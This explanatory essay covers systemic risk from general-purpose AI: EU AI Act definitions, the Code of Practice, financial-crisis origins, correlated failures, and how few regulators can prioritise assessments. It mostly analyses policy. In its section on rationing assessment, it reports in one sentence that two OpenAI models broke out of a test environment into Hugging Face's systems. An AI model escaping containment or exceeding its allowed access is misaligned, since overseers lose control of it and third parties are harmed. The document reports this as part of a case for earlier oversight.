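# Systemic risk from advanced AI and how to decide which systems to assess first

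## The problem of assessing risk when AI systems are many and assessors few

Systemic risk is the risk of harm to the working of a whole system, such as a market, a health service or a society. Most risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are smaller, such as a chatbot giving bad advice that harms only one customer. A risk becomes systemic when the harm reaches far beyond a product's users because many people depend on the same technology, failures spread, or small effects add up. Governments and AI companies have begun to look for such risks in advance, but nobody has enough specialists, time or access to the technology to examine every product closely, so assessors have to choose which products to examine first.

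### From a trained model to the person it affects

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to produce text. A software firm pays for access to the model and builds a hiring tool around it, adding instructions for grading CVs, a filter that removes photographs and an interface for recruiters. A supermarket chain buys the tool. When a woman applies to be a shift manager, the tool ranks her CV last, and no recruiter opens it. She has never heard of the software firm or the company that trained the model.

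The company trained a model, and the supermarket bought a system built on it. For present-day AI, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use those parameters), and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The legal terms for the parties come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI (*Article 3*, European Commission online text). A provider develops a model or system and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The software firm is a downstream provider, because it builds someone else's model into a system. The supermarket is a deployer, an organisation that uses a system in its own work. The value chain runs from the model's provider through these firms to the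 applicant.

Companies along that chain know different things about the system. The software firm can test how its tool grades CVs but did not see how the underlying model was trained. The model's provider did, but may not know that a supermarket is using the tool to reject job applicants. This is why the law obliges model providers to pass documentation down the chain. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that downstream firms need to understand a model well, both to build it into their products and to meet their own legal duties.

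The line between an AI model and the system built on it can determine who is responsible for a harm, and so whom an assessor should examine. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted them and not the underlying model, because components they had added drew out the behaviour. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in training, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. The data may well have stayed embedded in the model, where changes to the service could not remove it. Existing definitions are not much help in separating model from system. Sun and colleagues collected definitions from laws, standards and academic papers, and counted 83 for "AI system" and related terms but only 43 for "AI model", many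 of them derived from definitions of "AI system".

The distinction matters most for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and go into many products. Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the European Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, sorted AI by its use, so a tool for screening job applicants would face strict duties and a spam filter would not. This approach did not work well for a model that could be used in thousands of applications. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that raised this objection at the time, so he is not a neutral source, but the objection seems right. A fault in the software firm's photograph filter affects one product, whereas a fault in a general-purpose model affects every product that relies on the same behaviour, and an assessor who examines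 those products one by one may mistake it for many unrelated defects.

### Likelihood, severity, exposure and vulnerability

In the EU AI Act, risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. For a technology with many users, it helps to split this further into exposure, which is the number of people or organisations a fault can reach, and vulnerability, which is how easily the fault hurts those it reaches.

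Suppose the model behind the hiring tool treats a career break as a sign of unreliability, and that this wrongly sinks one application in a hundred. One employer uses the tool on 1,000 applicants, and ten people lose a fair hearing. Now put the same model beneath hiring products that screen a billion applicants. The fault has not changed at all, and ten million people lose a fair hearing. If *p* is the probability that the fault exists and nobody catches it, *N* the number of people exposed and *v* the share of them it harms, then

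expected number of people harmed = *p* × *N* × *v*.

If *p* is one in ten, the expected number is one person in the small case and a million in the large one. Laboratory tests of the model help estimate *p* and, to some extent, *v*, but they give no information about *N*, which depends on who has bought what along the value chain.

Vulnerability can change while everything else stays the same. If recruiters reread every rejected CV and correct nine out of ten wrongful rejections, the number of people wronged falls from ten million to one million. Severity also varies separately, since a rejection does little harm to someone with three other offers and a great deal to someone whose savings have run out.

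Adding up individual losses one at a time understates the total harm when several employers use tools that run on the same model. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can try another, but if that employer's tool runs on the same model, she meets the same fault again. The harm to each person therefore grows as the number of people exposed grows. Economists who study banks have long worried about this kind of dependence, and the term "systemic risk" comes from them.

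### Where the term comes from

A bank lets customers withdraw their deposits at any time but lends most of the money out for longer periods, so it cannot repay everyone on the same day. If enough depositors suspect trouble and rush to withdraw their money, even a sound bank can run short of cash, and the sight of this can set off runs on other banks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the concept of systemic risk to the bank runs of the 1930s. Financial economists formalized it in the 1980s and 1990s, and it entered policy most visibly with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, a study by central banks of how banks settle payments with one another.

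The most cited definition of systemic risk comes from *What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003): "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in its parts. Kaufman and Scott found that people were using the term for three different things. The first is a big shock that hits most of an economy at once. The second is a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), and B then defaults on Bank C. The third can happen even if the banks owe each other nothing. When one fails, depositors notice which others hold similar loans and withdraw their money from those too.

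Kaufman and Scott doubted that chain reactions among healthy banks were common, and their best example shows that a bank can be exposed to another's failure without being vulnerable to it. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. Federal authorities protected all its creditors, so none of those banks lost anything. Congressional staff calculated that without this protection, a loss of sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual figure, would have cost 27 banks more than their capital. At ten cents, no bank would have lost that much. Few banks were vulnerable because most had kept their stake in Continental small relative to their own capital.

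That was a reasonable reading of the American evidence in 2003, but it did not prepare anyone for the crisis of 2007–2008. Banks in many countries held securities that contained losses on American mortgages. Lenders could not tell who was in trouble, and credit dried up even for firms that had nothing to do with housing. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* still rated Kaufman and Scott's definition as probably the best available, but noted that the word "breakdown" was vague. Under that definition, it is unclear whether the run on Northern Rock, a single British bank, put the financial system at risk of a breakdown. Hendricks (2009), in *Defining Systemic Risk*, offered two replacements. The first is based on a loss of confidence serious enough to damage the real economy, the part that produces goods and services. The second describes a system moving from one stable state to a much worse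 one, with feedback that makes the change hard to reverse.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up a board to oversee the financial system as a whole, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" with the potential for "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". This definition includes harm to people who depend on the system, whereas Kaufman and Scott's stops at the system's breakdown. Under the EU's definition, a bank's troubles count because of what they could do to a factory or a household that has never dealt with the bank. A later amendment, recorded in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, widened the definition so that serious harm to the economy of a single member state is enough.

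Systemic risk is often described as losses running along a chain of institutions. Hacker and colleagues credit this description to the legal scholar Schwarcz, who refined the concept after the 2008 financial crisis, but Kaufman had used nearly the same words in 1995. The term has since taken on a different meaning in AI law, where the EU AI Act ties it to the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

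According to the preamble to the 2010 Regulation, the supervisors of the time had failed to prevent excessive risks from building up across the system. Inspecting institutions one at a time had not been enough. That lesson probably applies to AI too, though the tools for measuring risk transfer less well. A bank's accounts show its capital and its loans to other banks, but there is no comparable figure for how large a fault in a language model an employer or a hospital could absorb.

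### Why assessment has to be rationed

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Its AI Office is responsible for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. Uuk put the whole office at more than 125 in July, including lawyers and economists, while Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* relays a parliamentary answer that gives more than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit. The counts may differ because they were taken on different dates or define staff differently, but the team is small on any of them. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the compliance and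 safety units alone needed at least 200 people, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* noted in 2025.

The few assessors have many models and applications to examine. In late August 2026 the office sent its first formal requests for information, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one batch went to more than 30 companies that had not yet published summaries of their training data. The market therefore had at least 30 providers of general-purpose models, not counting those that had already complied. Most are probably far from the frontier, but someone has to check. There are far more applications than models. If a single model supports 1,000 applications and an assessor spends one working day on each, a team of 36 needs more than five weeks to assess them all. National authorities are responsible for most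 such applications, so the work is divided among more assessors, but the total stays the same.

Assessors also need access to the models, which more staff would not secure. They can read a company's documents without touching the model, and the August requests were for such information, but running tests requires the model itself. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express, October 2026) reports that the EU waited months to test Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, after US export control orders, and that an EU official conceded this could happen again. It is also unsettled how early assessors may step in. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so serious harm can begin before a model goes on sale. Four members of the European Parliament maintain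 that the current rules do not cover research and testing. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

Assessors also have little time. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which EU officials warn that fierce competition is pushing companies to release powerful models without sufficient safety testing. An assessment that begins months after a release cannot inform the decision to release. The newsletter also carries an open letter from several civil society groups, who complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU has too little capacity to check claims about matters such as computing power or test results. Providers therefore supply much of the information used to decide whether they face the closest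 scrutiny.

Anyone allocating the time of a few dozen specialists needs to know what makes a risk systemic rather than just serious for the people it affects. They also need a way to rank two models when one is more capable and far more people depend on the other. Finally, they need to estimate the damage in advance, although the clearest evidence of *N* and *v* arrives only after a fault has caused harm.

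## What makes a risk systemic

Some of the EU AI Act's strictest duties cover only risks that meet its definition of systemic risk. If thousands of employers use a model to screen job applicants, whether its provider must treat discrimination as a systemic risk may depend on how a regulator interprets a few words of that definition.

### The definition in the EU AI Act

The definition in Article 3(65), in the European Commission's online text, covers only general-purpose AI models. A risk has to meet three conditions:

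- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from reach, or from harm (actual or reasonably foreseeable) to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain".

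A model that treats career breaks as a sign of unreliability easily meets the condition about spread, since every hiring product built on it can inherit the fault. Hacker and colleagues call this vertical diffusion and contrast it with the horizontal spread of harmful content among users, which is the focus of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms.

The condition fits less well when harm spreads outside the value chain. If someone builds a pathogen with a model's help, the disease passes from person to person. Yet the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can follow to comply with the Act, treats biological attacks as a systemic risk. The Code probably applies the condition to the spread of the dangerous capability, since any product built on the model might offer the same help. That reading is sensible,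 but the definition does not state it.

The condition about the Union market is harder to justify. It may come from the Act's legal basis, a treaty article that lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market. Read narrowly, the condition covers only economic harm, and a model that produced false statements about thousands of private citizens might injure their rights without affecting any market. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broad reading, in which the EU's market is a legal construction whose rules include fundamental rights, so damage to those rights is also damage to the market. This stretches the ordinary sense of "market", but on the narrow reading the mention of fundamental rights would add very little. They would rather delete the condition altogether, noting that the DSA has the same legal basis but no such condition. The choice of reading hardly matters for the hiring model,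 because keeping capable people out of jobs is an economic loss either way.

### Three readings of "specific to"

Most of the argument is about what it means for a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings.

The strictest reading of "systemic risk" covers only kinds of risk that exist solely in the most advanced models, and hardly any do. Older models can already assist with cyberattacks and disinformation, so this reading would exclude many of the dangers that legislators had in mind.

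On a more moderate reading, a risk qualifies if the probability and severity of harm, taken together, are significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen unaided, a 2% chance with an older model and a 20% chance with the newest. Both models pose the same kind of risk, but it qualifies because the newest model poses far more of it. A risk that is roughly equal in old and new models does not qualify, even if it is high in absolute terms.

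Under the loosest reading, the capability behind a risk only has to be one that the most advanced models have, even if older models have it too. Writing text would qualify, so large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) would count as systemic risks.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. Recital 110, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach, which suggests that systemic risk is a matter of degree. The AI Office assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities go beyond ordinary generation of text or images. Article 51, which sets out how to classify models, also relies on benchmarks and computing power, which would be odd tests for an ability that nearly every model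 has.

This is a convincing interpretation of the text. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also describe the link to frontier capabilities as the core of the definition, in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it.

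Whether a model poses "systemic risk" in the legal sense therefore depends on its competitors. When rivals overtake it, it can lose that status even though the same people still use it for the same purposes and its faults remain. Hacker and colleagues call this a moving target problem. If progress stalled and many companies caught up, it would also become unclear which models were the most advanced.

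Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. It is a useful measure for deliberate misuse, because restraining the newest model prevents little harm if an attacker can get the same help from an older one. It is a poor measure of harm to people who do not choose which model is used on them. If a hiring model wrongly ranks a woman's CV near the bottom, for example, she is harmed even if last year's model had the same fault.

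### Criteria based on the harm

Hacker and colleagues propose a definition that does not depend on how advanced a model is. They collected definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and drew four criteria from them:

- Scale: the harm affects a large part of a system.
- Collective harm: the damage exceeds the sum of the injuries to individuals, as when people stop trusting a shared source of information.
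- Irreversibility: the harm lasts, and may be impossible to undo.
- Complexity: the parts of the system interact, so that nobody can fully predict or contain the effects of a failure.

The biased hiring model meets all four if enough firms use it. It wrongs many people, and it compounds the disadvantages of groups that already struggle to get work, housing or credit. Correcting the model later does not give people back the years they spent out of work. Downstream products may also amplify the bias in ways the model's provider did not foresee.

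The same paper distinguishes four levels at which systemic risk can arise. The first is a single model, whose faults appear everywhere at once when many organisations depend on it. The second is a group of models, which can fail together, for instance because their developers trained them on similar data. The third is the integration of a model with a platform, whose recommendation algorithms carry the model's output to millions of people. The fourth is an institution, which can turn past bias into established practice when it builds a model into decisions such as where to send police patrols.

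This framework's strength is that it starts from the people harmed, but it counts many kinds of risk as systemic. Hacker and colleagues test it on discrimination, hallucinations and environmental damage, and conclude that all three qualify. They exclude isolated errors, such as ChatGPT's false claim linking a Norwegian man to child murder. That distinction is useful, but they don't set a minimum scale or specify how many of the criteria a risk must meet, so an assessor with time for only two models out of ten would need something more precise.

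Hacker and colleagues suggest that the law define systemic risk broadly and decide separately which models should face extra duties. A legislature might limit those duties to large companies or recent models to save money, spare small firms or give everyone a clear rule. These are reasonable grounds, but they don't imply that other models are harmless. The EU AI Act combines the two decisions, so a risk common to old and new models appears not to count as systemic. Hacker and colleagues object that image models well behind the frontier have already produced sexualised pictures of real people.

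### Uncertainty written into the law

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) doubts that better wording would solve the problem. He argues that legislators did not know what harm general-purpose models would do, and that they made this uncertainty a permanent part of the law. The law defines high-impact capabilities as whatever the best models can do at the time, so a provider has no fixed standard to plan for. Officials can apply the test only by looking back at existing models.

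He borrows an example from EU fisheries policy. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, on the theory that this would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned whether it was wise to keep catching the largest fish, since this removed the genes that made them large. The EU had written into law a scientific assumption that did not last.

The example seems to support a flexible definition at least as much as it counts against one. A closed list of AI harms from 2024 could have aged just as badly as the rule on nets. Carey accepts part of this point. He notes that detailed rules keep regulators from adapting, though he also says companies can't anticipate what vague rules will require of them.

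Carey's argument about who resolves the uncertainty is stronger. The Act leaves much of the meaning of systemic risk to the Code of Practice and to companies' own assessments. Carey expects companies to favour risks that engineers can measure, and he sees evidence of this in the Code's treatment of fundamental rights. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and more than a thousand interested parties took part. But a provider still initially decides which of its model's risks meet the definition, and it has to pay for the further work if one does.

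Carey also finds a gap between how the law treats models and how it treats the systems built on them. A firm can build a product on a model that the law classes as posing systemic risk but face only light duties, because the product itself does not count as high-risk. People encounter the model through that product, so any harm would also reach them through it.

### Lists of systemic risks

Another way to define the term is to list the risks it covers. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened each title and abstract, which left 112 documents for a closer check. The review included 86 of these.

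From these they derived 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. They also listed 50 sources of risk, including dangerous races between developers, people's tendency to trust automated advice too readily, and the dominance of a few models. They concluded that most of the risks build up gradually and have several causes, as climate change does.

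The taxonomy shows what academics worry about, but Uuk and colleagues state that they did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. They also state that many of the documents had not been peer reviewed and that this first version came from a rapid reading. The categories overlap. Discrimination violates fundamental rights, and harm in any of the other categories could also be an irreversible change.

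Another difficulty is that the paper adopts the Act's definition and then uses "systemic risk" to mean any large-scale risk to society. Its search terms included "catastrophic risk", "existential risk" and "structural risk" as well as "systemic risk". It therefore gives a good overview of large-scale concerns about AI but cannot distinguish systemic risk from the others. It is also not fully independent of the framework by Hacker and colleagues, because Kasirzadeh is an author of both.

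The Code of Practice has a shorter list, because providers have to act on it. Appendix 1, in the Future of Life Institute edition, starts with five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then gives three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65), and six contributing ones. A risk is more likely to count if it

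- increases with a model's capabilities;
- increases with its reach;
- can materialise faster than people can respond;
- can set off other risks or a chain reaction;
- is difficult or impossible to reverse;
- allows a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm.

Several of these resemble the criteria of Hacker and colleagues. The last does not, and it helps explain why the drafters put four "specified" systemic risks on their main list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess these four and are expected to look for others.

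The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "systemic risks" differently from the Code. It sorts risks by how they arise, and its "systemic risks" section covers effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. It puts biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, so none of the Code's four specified systemic risks appears in that section. Manipulation and the loss of autonomy overlap somewhat, since both affect people's control over their own judgement, but the section on autonomy is mainly about people who rely on AI too heavily without anyone manipulating them.

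The international report has also changed its own list of systemic risks. The 2025 edition included privacy and environmental risks, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's critique *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). A company that says it has assessed its "systemic risks" could therefore have done very different work depending on which document it followed.

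### Catastrophic, existential and structural risk

Systemic risk differs from catastrophic and existential risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe harm, usually from an identifiable event. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. Systemic harm can be far less severe than either, and it can build up over years without any incident that would meet California's threshold.

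Structural risk concerns the causes of harm. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that dividing the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents led people to look only at the last step before the harm. They asked how the technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Suppose better sensors and image analysis allow a state to find its rival's nuclear submarines. The rival, fearing the loss of its ability to retaliate, might launch its missiles early in a crisis. Nobody has misused the technology and it has worked as intended, but it has made war more likely.

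A structural cause can produce systemic harm, and the nuclear example would also be catastrophic. But these terms do not always apply together. An ordinary engineering mistake in a widely used hiring model can do systemic harm, yet it is an accident in the older scheme. The cause matters for prevention because a company can correct a mistake in its own model but cannot by itself remove the pressures that lead states or competitors to take risks.

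### Four cases

The table applies each definition to four cases, using the reading of Article 3(65) based on the level of risk. Most of the verdicts are based on the wording of the definitions and are open to argument, but Hacker and colleagues do classify large-scale discrimination and the Grok case.

| Definition | Pandemic started by one person with a model's help | Biased hiring model used by thousands of firms | Grok's sexualised images on X | Small model that runs a power grid |
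|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of an entire system (Kaufman and Scott) | Yes | Probably not: hiring continues, but unfairly | No | Yes, if the grid fails |
| Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act | Yes, if advanced models add much more risk than older ones | Disputed | Doubtful: older models can make such images | No |
| The Code's four specified risks | Yes | No | No | No |
| The Code's further examples | Already on the main list | Named (non-discrimination) | Named (intimate images without consent, child sexual abuse material) | Infrastructure is named, but the Code does not cover this model |
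| Four criteria of Hacker and colleagues | Yes, but it fits none of their levels well | Yes: single model | Yes: model and platform | Yes: closest to model and institution |
| Taxonomy of Uuk and colleagues | Warfare | Discrimination | Fundamental rights | No category, though reliance on AI in critical sectors is a listed source |
| "Systemic risks" in the International AI Safety Report 2026 | No: malicious use | No: the labour heading concerns jobs and wages | No: malicious use | No: malfunction |
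| Catastrophic risk | Yes | No | Not on California's test | Yes, if a blackout is severe |
| Existential risk | Only in the most extreme case | No | No | No |
| Structural risk | Mainly misuse | Partly, if competition pushes firms towards the same tool | Mainly misuse | Mainly accident |

The pandemic is the easiest case for the Code, but an awkward one for the view that systemic risk is a failure of connected technology. One malicious user of the model is enough to cause it. The harm spreads through the health service, the economy and the transport network, and has little to do with how popular the model is. The four levels of Hacker and colleagues therefore do not fit, because they all assume that organisations have adopted AI widely or built it into something important, and Kaufman and Scott's idea of a big shock fits better.

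The risk in the Grok case came almost entirely from where the model was deployed. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. In the winter of 2025–26, users asked it to turn photographs of real people, mostly women, into sexualised images, which it posted in public replies. Some of the images showed children. Hacker and colleagues call this a nearly perfect example of a risk from integrating a model with a platform. Software for "undressing" people in photographs already existed, so the capability was not specific to frontier models, but X brought together the tool, the victims' photographs and a large audience.

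A test of the model alone could show that it would make such images, but would give little idea of how many people would request or see them. The DSA is better suited to this case because it covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology, and requires them to assess risks to fundamental rights. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model built into such a platform is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties unless significant risks arise that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues accept this arrangement only if the platform's assessment examines how the model and the platform increase each other's risks. Separate teams assessing the model and the platform could easily miss this interaction.

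Carey argues that a model below the Act's computing threshold could pose a systemic risk if an operator built it into critical infrastructure such as the power grid. The objection to the threshold is sound, but Article 3(65) would exclude many such models anyway because they are not general-purpose models. A model trained only to balance electricity supply, for example, would be excluded. It is still regulated, because the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems cover safety components in the supply of electricity. The disagreement is therefore partly about the label "systemic risk". However, anyone deciding what to assess first would be wrong to take "no systemic risk" under Article 3(65) to mean that the grid is safe.

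### Why discrimination is not one of the Code's four specified risks

The definitions split most evenly over the hiring model, and the risk it illustrates, discrimination, was at the centre of the main political dispute over the Code. In March 2025 the European Commission published the independent experts' third draft, which had a safety section for the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that providers could choose to consider.

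CDT quotes the drafters as saying that such risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", but they did not claim that discrimination was unimportant. They meant the Act's rules for AI systems, the EU's data protection law, the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest digital companies. In their draft, they also told providers to select a further risk only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

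Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that the AI Act's lead negotiators disagreed. They wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, arguing that these risks can arise simply because many people adopt a model. Their account of what they meant deserves some weight, but the text they agreed on contains the words "specific to".

The evidence on whether discrimination meets that condition is mixed. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which larger models showed less explicit bias after training on feedback, and other research in which implicit bias grew with size in the Llama and GPT model families. CDT cites work on African-American English in which larger models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against it. Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination does qualify, partly because people use the most advanced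 models more widely and trust them more. This argument relies more on wide use than on capability. If wide use were enough, almost any fault in a popular model would qualify.

CDT's argument is stronger on the other laws. The DSA applies to a model's provider only if the provider also runs a very large platform or search engine, and the Digital Markets Act contains no duty to assess fundamental rights. Data protection law may apply to models, but regulators have left much of that question to case-by-case decisions. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest, since they cover hiring tools, but the maker of such a tool must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information.

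The final Code is a compromise. It names non-discrimination among the examples that providers must draw on when they identify risks, and it lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk. But the four specified risks are still the only ones that every provider must assess, and a provider can still conclude that bias is not specific to advanced capabilities. A joint letter from civil society groups on the third draft, which CDT (2025) published, warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had identified, and so would miss any it had left out.

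The drafters' reason is strongest when a tool's maker introduced the bias and weakest when the fault is in the underlying model. A software firm can filter a biased model's output or switch to another model, so CDT probably goes too far in claiming that the duty on high-risk systems misses such faults altogether. But the firm usually cannot retrain the model, and the third draft did not require the model's provider to tell the firm what measures it had taken to detect bias. Each firm that built a hiring tool on the model might then have to discover the same fault on its own.

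## How one failure becomes widespread harm

A fault in one AI model can harm a whole society in three ways. In correlated failure, many organisations rely on the model and fail together. In contagion, one failure causes others. In accumulating harm, the model does a little harm so often that the total becomes large. An assessor needs to know which of these to expect, because a precaution against one may do nothing about another. For example, a second supplier protects a hospital from an outage at the first, but doesn't help people who have gradually stopped checking what any AI model tells them.

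### A hundred hospitals and one model

Suppose 100 hospitals each use an AI model to sort emergency patients by urgency, and each hospital has a 1% chance of a failure in a given year. They could use 100 different models that fail independently, or all use the same one.

| | 100 independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no hospital has a failure | 37% | 99% |
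| Chance that all 100 fail together | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The expected number is the same, so the formula *p* × *N* × *v* gives the same result in both cases. But the chance that all 100 independent models fail is 0.01^100, which is effectively zero, while the chance that the shared model fails is 1 in 100.

The shared model also makes years without any failure more common. With independent models, at least one fails in nearly two years out of three. A regulator who looks back over ten years of the shared model has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and may conclude that the model is safe.

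Whether the shared model is worse depends on how harm grows when failures coincide. If one hospital loses its system, ambulances can take patients to another, but not if all 100 hospitals lose it on the same night. If each failure only delayed some letters, though, 100 delays in one year would be no worse than one delay a year for a century.

Shared dependence on one supplier caused widespread disruption on 19 July 2024, though no AI model was involved. The security software company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Each computer had received the faulty file from CrowdStrike, not from another infected machine. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in under an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand. Fewer than 1% of all Windows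 computers crashed, but several industries were disrupted because so many of the affected computers belonged to large organisations that provide essential services.

General-purpose AI models could fail in a similar way. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underlie products in healthcare, finance and education. Hacker and colleagues class this as single-model risk, the first of their four levels. Such a failure could be harder to notice than the CrowdStrike outage, because a computer crash is obvious within minutes, while a model that misjudges certain patients keeps running.

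### What happens when employers share a ranking

Shared dependence on a system can cause harm even when the system doesn't fail. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking, including its mistakes. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

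Suppose the algorithm ranks the best candidate first and, by mistake, a poor one second. If both firms use it, one hires the best candidate and the other hires the poor one. If that firm had used its own evaluator, it would have assessed the remaining candidates independently and might well have avoided the mistake.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two competing firms can both end up worse off by adopting the same hiring algorithm, under two conditions. The first is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The second is that the firm that picks second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if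 neither adopted it.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked examples, the loss is small. With three candidates and one common assumption about errors, the people hired are worth about 4% less in total. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. In another standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and an algorithm that is much more accurate than people improves hiring even if everyone uses it. Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct cases with far larger losses, but it is unclear whether real labour markets resemble them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that this kind of monoculture does not seem to be a grave threat to overall welfare.

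These models measure how good the hired people are, so we learn little from them about applicants whom every firm rejects. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of these shared rejections. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, we would expect both to wrongly reject 1% if their errors were independent. If both actually wrongly reject 3%, the ratio is 3.

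They then trained simple prediction models on German loan records and US census survey data to predict, for example, whether someone had a job or health insurance. In one arrangement, all the models learned from the same people's records, while in the other, each learned from different people drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the ratio but barely changed the models' error rates, so an assessor who tested each model separately would have seen almost no difference between the two arrangements.

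In the census data, the overlap was also much greater for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1. An audit that compares groups' average results, as many audits of hiring tools do, could therefore miss a person whom every tool rejects.

Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether tools built on the same model fail on the same people, with mixed results. They adapted CLIP, a general model for images, to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or necklaces. They expected these tools to share more failures than tools trained from scratch, but found the opposite. They suspect CLIP's broader training kept the tools from learning the oddities of one collection of photographs. Among the tools built on CLIP, those that used the original model unchanged shared more failures than those that used a retrained version, and a test with a language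 model gave a similar result. The models were small by today's standards, and none of the tasks was a real decision about a job or a loan. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that two products will fail together just because they share a model.

### Different models that make the same mistakes

An employer might hope to avoid shared failures by choosing a different supplier from its competitors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection this gives in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

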